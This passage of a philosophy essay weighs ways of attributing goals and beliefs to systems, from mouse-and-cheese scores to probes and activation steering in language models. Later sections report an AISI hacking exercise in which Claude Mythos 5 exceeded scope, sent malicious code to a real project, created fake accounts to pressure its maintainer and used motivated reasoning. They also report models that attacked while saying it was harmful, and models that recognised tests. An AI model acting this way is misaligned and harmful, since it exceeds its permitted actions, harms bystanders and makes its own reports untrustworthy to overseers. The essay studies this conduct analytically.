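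Another result is that even an observer with perfect knowledge of a system's behaviour may not be able to tell which part of an explanation belongs to its beliefs and which to its desires. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. It then enters room X if it succeeded and room Y if it failed, but it can't tell the rooms apart. Action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y. To maximise its chance of succeeding at least once, the system should always choose B, since in X it has already succeeded. An observer can say that it wants success now and behaves as if it were sure of being in Y, or that it correctly thinks X is nine times likelier but doesn't care about succeeding twice. Both descriptions are permissible and predict the same action.

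### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system by supposing it pursues a certain goal than by supposing it acts at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the system could achieve. For each level, they use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. For a single choice, this behaviour selects action a with a probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where β says how strongly the goal influences the choice. The score is

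the largest value, over all β, of the average of ln p(a), minus ln(1/k),

where p(a) is the predicted probability of the action actually taken and k is the number of available actions. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a mouse chooses between two paths, can tell which one has cheese, and takes that path 90% of the time. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

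1. The model's probability of taking the path with cheese is e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β). The best prediction sets this at 0.9, which makes β equal to ln 3, or about 1.10.
2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33.
3. For random choice it is ln ½, or about −0.69.
4. The difference is about 0.37 nats.

A mouse that took the cheese 80% of the time would score 0.19, one that always took it would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0. The score grows with the amount of evidence. If the 90% mouse took the cheese in nine of ten choices, its behaviour would be about 40 times more probable under the hypothesis that it pursues cheese than under random choice. This is the same sort of saving as in the chess program calculation.

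Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because a smaller β makes up for the difference. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because the score depends on how strongly its behaviour is related to cheese, regardless of direction. MacDermott and colleagues note that it would be easy to add a minus sign for such cases.

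If we don't know the goal, we can search for the utility function with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this with a program that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff and reach a target. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the program's actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to hit and reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming. But the best score the search found stayed between 32 and 36. The program always went to the nearest target squares, so its behavior fit the narrower goal of reaching those squares better than the goal the programmers had set.

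### The empty maze

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can objectively measure goal-directedness. They start with a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so a wandering mouse can't be distinguished from one that is searching as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that the mouse scores zero because it can't influence whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in that maze, so all behaviours count as equally directed towards cheese.

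They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, and think the result might depend on whether we say that the mouse affects the outcome. But if every action has the same utility, the model can predict only random choice, so the score is zero however we describe the mouse's influence.

The empty maze is a more serious case, because a mouse can want cheese when there is none. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures evidence of goals, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. They thereby answer the technical objection, but also concede that the score doesn't measure wanting. To find out what the mouse wants, we would have to put it in a maze where its choices affect what it gets.

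### How fine is a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard next object that we can always describe a goal more finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. When two descriptions of the goal differ only in that one adds a condition, it is often unclear how behaviour could support one over the other.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. Suppose the cheese was the only yellow object in the first maze. The goals "reach cheese" and "reach something yellow" then predict the same choices, and both score 0.37. If we put a yellow sponge on the other path and the mouse still takes the cheese 90% of the time, "reach cheese" scores 0.37 again, but "reach something yellow" scores zero because both paths now lead to something yellow.

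*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such experiments can in principle identify a system's goal if the observer can design the environments and observe everything relevant, and if the system pursues its goal perfectly and carries it over to every new setting. Real mice don't meet these conditions, and we could never test every distinction anyway.

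Some distinctions can't show up in choices. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect one outcome only through another, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. If a mouse presses a lever that opens a box of cheese, it therefore scores at least as high for the goal of opening the box as for the goal of getting the cheese. McGregor and colleagues raise a similar problem about beliefs. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but a theory that describes beliefs only by which situations the person thinks possible treats these as the same belief.

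This objection is strong against the claim that a score identifies a system's one exact goal, but weaker against the claim that the mouse has a goal at all. When a thirsty woman walks to a tap, there may be no fact about whether she wants water at 10 degrees or at 12, but we still say she wants a drink.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other. Whether the first should follow the second may depend on whether the second is bluffing, which depends on what the second expects of the first. They argue that the models used by MacDermott and colleagues can't represent this circular dependence, and that more general models quickly become too large to compute. We can often avoid the circularity by letting each mouse respond to what the other did a moment earlier, but that doesn't make bluffing easier to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that failing to measure something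 doesn't show that it is absent.

### Looking for a goal inside

An alternative is to look inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into kinds, to recognise goal-directed systems. Their score for a behaviour is the probability of getting it by picking a reward at random and working out how to obtain that reward, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a behaviour at random.

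They generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, solved half of them, and filled in random actions for the rest. The best way to tell the solutions from the random actions was to check whether the behaviour kept the system stuck in one state. They later applied a related method to the internal activity of a language model.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a classifier can find goals this way in general. The same goal may be realised in different ways, even within one system. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system. A mouse might search for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus even if she doesn't know it.

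To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Swapping two of a network's hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of connection strengths but not what the network does. A classifier that reads the raw list may therefore miss something that would be obvious from testing the network on a few examples. The networks also only sorted points into two groups, and didn't pursue anything over a series of steps. The experiment shows that one way of looking for a task inside a network can fail. A biologist who couldn't find thirst in a list of a brain's connections might still find it by watching which neurons respond when the animal needs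 water.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't want researchers to abandon these measures. They accept that a score can be useful if its users state their assumptions, but they regard it as a measure of how well a formal model fits a system. They recommend simulating several agents to see how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first deciding what any agent's goal is.

### What the observer chooses

Abel and colleagues list four choices an observer must make before deciding whether something is an agent: where to draw the boundary around the system, which variables will show whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They illustrate the first choice with an example from Niels Bohr. We can treat a stick in someone's hand as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing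 with it. They call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that something is an agent only relative to a reference frame.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a feature of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests an answer to this kind of worry: a formal measure makes its interpretation explicit and is relative to a list of candidate goals.

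That answer is right for the mouse once we have fixed the two paths and the goal of getting cheese. The score is then 0.37 for everyone, whatever they think about mice. Velocity is also relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. But physicists have exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and can say what stays the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, let alone given rules of this kind.

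The robot with the counter suggests what such rules might preserve. It can't be both 69% and 94% sure that the cheese is on the left, so an interpretation can be consistent without being true. But on every interpretation that treats its signals as more often right than wrong, the robot thinks the left door is more likely when the counter is above zero, and its confidence rises with the counter. We could say that it believes this much but has no exact degree of confidence. The belief we can attribute to it still depends on which interpretations we consider, and they will agree on less if we include stranger ones, such as that the robot mistrusts its signals and wants to point at the wrong door.

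The relation between the two descriptions, by contrast, can be exact. Once we have chosen an interpretation, each physical state of the robot determines one belief, so the belief supervenes on the mechanism. Several physical states can share a belief, which is multiple realisability inside a single machine. For example, if the robot had two counters, one for each kind of signal, five "left" and three "right" signals would give the same belief as two "left" and no "right". Someone who knew only the belief and the next signal could predict the next belief as well as someone who knew both counts.

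The belief has no separate effect in this relation, since the counter alone determines where the robot points. The relation also doesn't explain why a robot that tracks cheese exists. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, make the second criticism of work on interpretation in general. They credit this work with connecting an observer's description to a system's own dynamics, but say that it assumes a successful regulator without explaining how one could arise. A thermostat and a mouse could have the same score, even though an engineer built the thermostat to keep a room warm and the mouse looks for food because it would otherwise starve.

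## A language model: are both descriptions needed?

A language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. When its output can run commands or make moves in a game, engineers call it an agent. Its developers can describe everything it does as arithmetic, while the people who use it usually say it is trying to finish a task.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, is a convenient example because anyone can download it and inspect its roughly 21 billion weights, the numbers set by training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues gave it mazes to solve. Each maze is a square grid written as text, and at every step the model must choose LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN to move a marker toward a goal.

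A mechanistic description of how the model produces each piece of text runs as follows:

1. The program splits the text so far into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and replaces each token with a list of 2,880 numbers.
2. It passes the lists through 24 layers. Each layer combines them with the weights to calculate a new list for every token. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations.
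3. From the final list it calculates a score for every token that could come next.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token at random in line with them, adds it to the text and starts again.

A token with score s has a probability of eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all tokens. Suppose LEFT scores 3, UP scores 1, RIGHT and DOWN each score 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probabilities are then about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. MacDermott and colleagues use a formula of the same form to predict a mouse, but their scores measure how good each outcome is for the mouse. The language model's scores are whatever its weights produce.

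In an intentional description, the model wants to reach the goal and knows where the walls are. If a locked door blocks the way, it will fetch the key first.

The arithmetic gives an exact probability for every move, and it would also give exact probabilities for a damaged copy of the weights or a request for a sonnet. But to predict the model's move in a new maze, we have to do the whole calculation, which amounts to running the model. The intentional description is too imprecise to distinguish an 81% probability of LEFT from a 90% one, but we can apply it to new mazes immediately. It also implies that turning a maze on its side should make no difference.

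### Testing for a goal from outside

These predictions mostly came true. In 100 runs with a locked door, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. Rotating or reflecting the mazes, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from texts about games. An observer could add a weak desire for keys to the intentional description, though nobody would have thought of it from the instructions alone. Unlike the desire Dennett imagines for a lectern, this one leads to a prediction that could prove false, namely that useless keys will attract the model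 in other mazes too.

Failing at a task can also mean that a system lacks the ability, not the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − result of random choice) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choice).

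In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the measuring tool had a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, that is about 0.8 centimetres for a single measurement, and averaging four measurements halves it. Suppose towers built from randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, a model that measured as carefully as it could would reach 17, and the actual towers average 16.5. The score is then 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75.

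Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately to estimate how well a model would do if it used its abilities fully. All the models measured a block more often when measuring was the whole task than when it was a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took only one measurement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

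Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Those models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The models ranked similarly across tasks, though, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. We can't tell from the score alone why it is low. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a model that takes only one measurement could be pursuing brevity rather than the goal in the instructions.

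### A map inside the model

A mistake can also come from a false belief. A person who walks into a dead end may be trying to reach the exit but misremembering the map. To test this explanation, Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each cell in a maze from gpt-oss-20b's activations. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the marker and the goal near their true positions, but was much less accurate about walls.

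They then worked out which moves would have been best if the probe's map were correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. That fits the idea that the model pursued the goal with a blurred picture of the maze. However, some agreement would occur by chance. On an unrelated map, a given move would be right a quarter of the time if only one of the four moves is best, and half the time if two are equally good. The agreement was 88% in fairly open mazes, where there are often several best moves, but 37% in the most maze-like ones. So the map probably explains some of the mistakes, but fewer than the average suggests.

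Finding such a map doesn't show that the model uses it, just as finding chess concepts in AlphaZero didn't show that they cause its moves. To find out whether an internal state affects behaviour, researchers have to change it, as Woodward's test for causes requires.

### Changing the plan

In an early experiment of this kind in 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that steered a mouse through mazes towards cheese. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in just one, they could often send the mouse to a different place.

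Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending with "rabbit". Anthropic explains in a plain account of this work that the researchers had guessed the model wrote word by word without much forethought, and only had to find a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

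They found instead that activity associated with "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit", which also rhymes. When they added activity associated with "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended with "green". The whole line changed to suit its new ending, as we would expect if the internal state works like a plan.

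*What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with a simpler method, using 1,050 lines from ten families of rhymes. The method is a form of steering, in which researchers add a list of numbers v to the activations h while the model runs:

new h = h + αv.

Here α sets the strength of the change. *What's the plan?* finds v by averaging the activations for lines with each of two rhymes and subtracting one average from the other. Adding v could change which rhyme a model produced. The method also worked on questions. If the answer is going to be "elephant", the model has to write "an" before it, so the paper examines whether steering the answer also changes the words that lead up to it.

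A rhyme is a small goal that lasts for a single line. In 2025, in research with Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues studied character traits, which are broader. They compared a model's activations under instructions to be malicious with its activations under instructions to be helpful, and did the same for other traits, such as flattering the user. Adding the difference to the model's activations made its answers more malicious or more flattering, even without the instructions.

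According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a consistent change in behaviour is evidence that the steered state influences that behaviour. However, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) raises the problem that steering with v can succeed without recreating a state that the model would enter by itself. Similarly, turning the hands of a clock changes the time it shows, but not in the way the clock's own mechanism does. The rhyme experiment partly avoids this problem, because the activity for "rabbit" appeared before anyone intervened.

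Steering can also fail. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to gpt-oss-20b and a maze with a key and a door. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. The researchers changed either that text or the activations, then checked whether the model switched to the move they intended.

| What they changed | How often the model made the intended move |
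|---|---|
| Added a sentence saying its second choice was correct, when the probability of its eventual move was below 70% | 100% |
| Added the same kind of sentence, when that probability was at least 95% | 62.5% |
| Added a direction associated with the intended move to the activations | 3.6% |
| Added a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replaced all the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision | 20.8% at the best layer |

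A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered. The non-neutral sentence only asserted that a move was correct and gave no reason, so the result shows suggestibility more than good judgement. Okcu and colleagues also point out that other changes to the activations might have worked.

### Knowing without acting

In the same experiment, Okcu and colleagues examined whether the model's moves fit its apparent beliefs. They estimated its beliefs with probes and its preferences from its choices. They define the belief–action gap as the expected value of the best move, given those beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made. Suppose the probes indicate an 80% chance that the goal is on the left, and moving towards it is worth 1 while moving away is worth 0. Going left then has an expected value of 0.8 and going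 right 0.2, so a model that goes right has a gap of 0.6.

On average, the gap fell from 0.47 before the model wrote its reasoning to 0.27 afterwards, even though the probes became less accurate at locating the marker. Writing out the reasoning therefore seems to have made the moves more consistent with the beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But the estimated preferences predicted only 29% of new moves before the reasoning, barely better than guessing among four options, and 45% after it. Some of the apparent improvement may come from this difference in predictive accuracy.

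In three reported cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a certain direction and still chose it. This is awkward for the intentional stance, which would have led us to predict a different move. Moving into a wall in a maze does no damage, but the same mismatch between answer and action has appeared in a much more serious setting.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its usual safeguards against hacking were off, and it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the project's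 maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

The model had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. If it had sincerely believed this, we could explain the attack as an honest mistake and predict that better information would prevent it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that prediction:

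1. When a task becomes too long, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet so that nothing it did could reach anyone.
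4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

After the researchers added roughly four pieces of information about who would suffer, the model more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But this information did not measurably reduce how often it attacked, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it refrained in 22 of 25 runs.

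Anyone who relied on the model's answers would have thought it believed the maintainer was real and wanted to avoid harming him, and would have wrongly predicted that it would stop. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. On the simpler question of whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

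Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in a kind of "motivated reasoning". For example, one of its arguments was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on.

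This is still an intentional description, since it treats the model as aiming to finish its task and adjusting its beliefs to suit that aim. So the replays are evidence against attributing a particular set of beliefs and desires to the model, not against intentional descriptions in general. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have carried over well to answering questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. That would explain the mismatch without anything like self-deception, but they lacked the details of the training needed to check this.

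A model's answers about itself are therefore weak evidence of what it will do. They have some value, since *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have added to their activations. But that doesn't show that a model can predict how it will act in the middle of a task.

### Whose goal is it?

Another explanation for the mismatch is that the goals don't belong to the model at all. On this view, a language model produces text for whatever character suits the situation, and only the character has goals. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds defended a version of this view in 2023. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other has to guess it. If a model plays the first part and we ask it to reveal the object, it may say "a pencil". If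 we generate the answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A person would have chosen an object at the start, but the model only kept its replies consistent with at least one object.

The steering experiments on character traits fit this view, since changing the activations made a helpful adviser malicious while the weights stayed the same. In Hofstadter's dialogue, the ants that once made up a mathematician later make up Aunt Hillary, who has no gift for mathematics. A new prompt can change a language model's character in a similar way within seconds.

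The view could also explain the replays. The model may be playing a careful adviser when it answers a question about harm and a determined competitor when it is in the middle of a hacking exercise. Researchers could test this by finding the direction in the activations that makes answers more careful and adding it during the exercise. If the attacks stopped, that would suggest the model had been playing different characters in the two situations.

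But a goal matters just as much to the people it affects if it belongs to a character. Unlike an actor playing a thief, a model playing a hacker can do real harm, because with internet access it can send malicious code. Anyone who holds this view also has to explain what stays the same across situations. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on different tasks, and the characters may account for only some of this consistency. Training could also give a model a tendency to finish tasks whichever character it plays.

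### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter long doubted that such programs understood anything. In a 2018 article for *The Atlantic*, he asked Google Translate to put a passage about "his car and her car" into French. French uses the same word for "his" and "her" before "car", so a translator has to find another way to make the contrast. The program wrote the same phrase twice, so the passage lost its point.

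In *The Economist* in June 2022, Hofstadter described asking GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date. He called the model "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea. His question was a good test of the intentional stance. GPT-3's fluent answers to ordinary questions made it easy to credit the model with knowledge about bridges, but its answer to this unusual question showed that doing so was a mistake.

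A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, he told a newspaper columnist that it was "scaring the daylights out of me". When Horgan asked him in June 2025 whether he still felt that way, he said he did, and that all of today's AI now frightened him, along with its apparently unstoppable momentum. In the 1990s he had written an essay about whether humanity's successors would count as "us" in the year 2493. He later changed the date to 2093, and he told Horgan that he now wondered about 2033.

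Hofstadter's fear shows that he no longer thinks such programs are shallow in a way that limits what they can do, but not whether he thinks they have desires. His theory suggests looking for symbols that stand for things and trigger other symbols, since he thinks meaning lies in them. The activity for "rabbit" is a little like such a symbol, because it occurs before the word appears and influences the words leading up to it. But a symbol for rabbits should also be connected to much of the system's other information about them, and an experiment on rhymes tests very little of that.

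### Predictions about new situations

People who warn of catastrophe from AI often argue that a future system will have the wrong goal and pursue it in ways we haven't seen before. One objection to this argument accepts that treating a system as an agent is often useful, but denies that this justifies the prediction:

1. We call a system goal-directed because a description of its goals has predicted its behaviour so far.
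2. Other descriptions would have predicted the same behaviour.
3. These descriptions disagree about some situations that have not yet occurred.
4. So we need a further reason to trust one of them there, such as knowledge of the system's mechanism, its training or the way similar systems have changed over time.

The network that steered a mouse illustrates the second and third steps. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, so "it wants cheese" and "it wants to go to the top right" predicted almost the same behaviour. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

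The argument counts equally against reassuring predictions. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't try, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
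| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, and someone who looked only at the last step of the attack would describe them the same way. But if their written reasons are a good guide, GPT-5.5 is more likely to attack when the obstacles are gone. Opus 5.5 is also hard to predict, because the newer Anthropic models more often recognised that someone was testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. "It avoids harm" and "it avoids harm when it suspects a test" fit the newer models' results about equally well,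 and they lead to different predictions only when the model doesn't suspect a test.

A defender of the intentional stance can rightly reply that we often predict what people will do in new situations without studying their brains. But we have a great deal of evidence about how people behave, and we have similar bodies and upbringings, so it is reasonable to expect similar reactions. We have much less evidence of this kind about a newly released model.

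The defender can also say that having a goal means being predictable in this way in both new and old situations. Knowledge of the mechanism would then be evidence that a system has a certain goal, but wouldn't replace the concept of a goal. This seems right, but the defender would then have to accept that past success alone doesn't establish which goal a system has, and the objection depends on that point.

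It doesn't follow that the mechanistic description would be enough. Like Dennett's Martians, someone who had only the 21 billion weights of gpt-oss-20b could predict every output without recognising which ones were mistakes. Researchers who change a model's activations rely on higher-level descriptions from the start. To calculate the direction for a rhyme, they have to sort lines by how they sound, and to find one for malice, they have to decide which answers are malicious. Nobody could do that sorting by looking only at the weights.

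The objection therefore requires a mechanism described at a useful level, such as "this activity stands for the planned word" or "this channel tracks the cheese". Such descriptions help us choose between goals that fit the same behaviour. If a channel tracks the cheese wherever it is, and changing the channel redirects the mouse, we have reason to expect the mouse to follow the cheese into new parts of the maze. If another part of the network biases the mouse towards the top right whatever the channel does, we can also expect some exceptions. Researchers have no comparable account of why Mythos 5 attacked, so they can't yet say with confidence where its successors would do the same.
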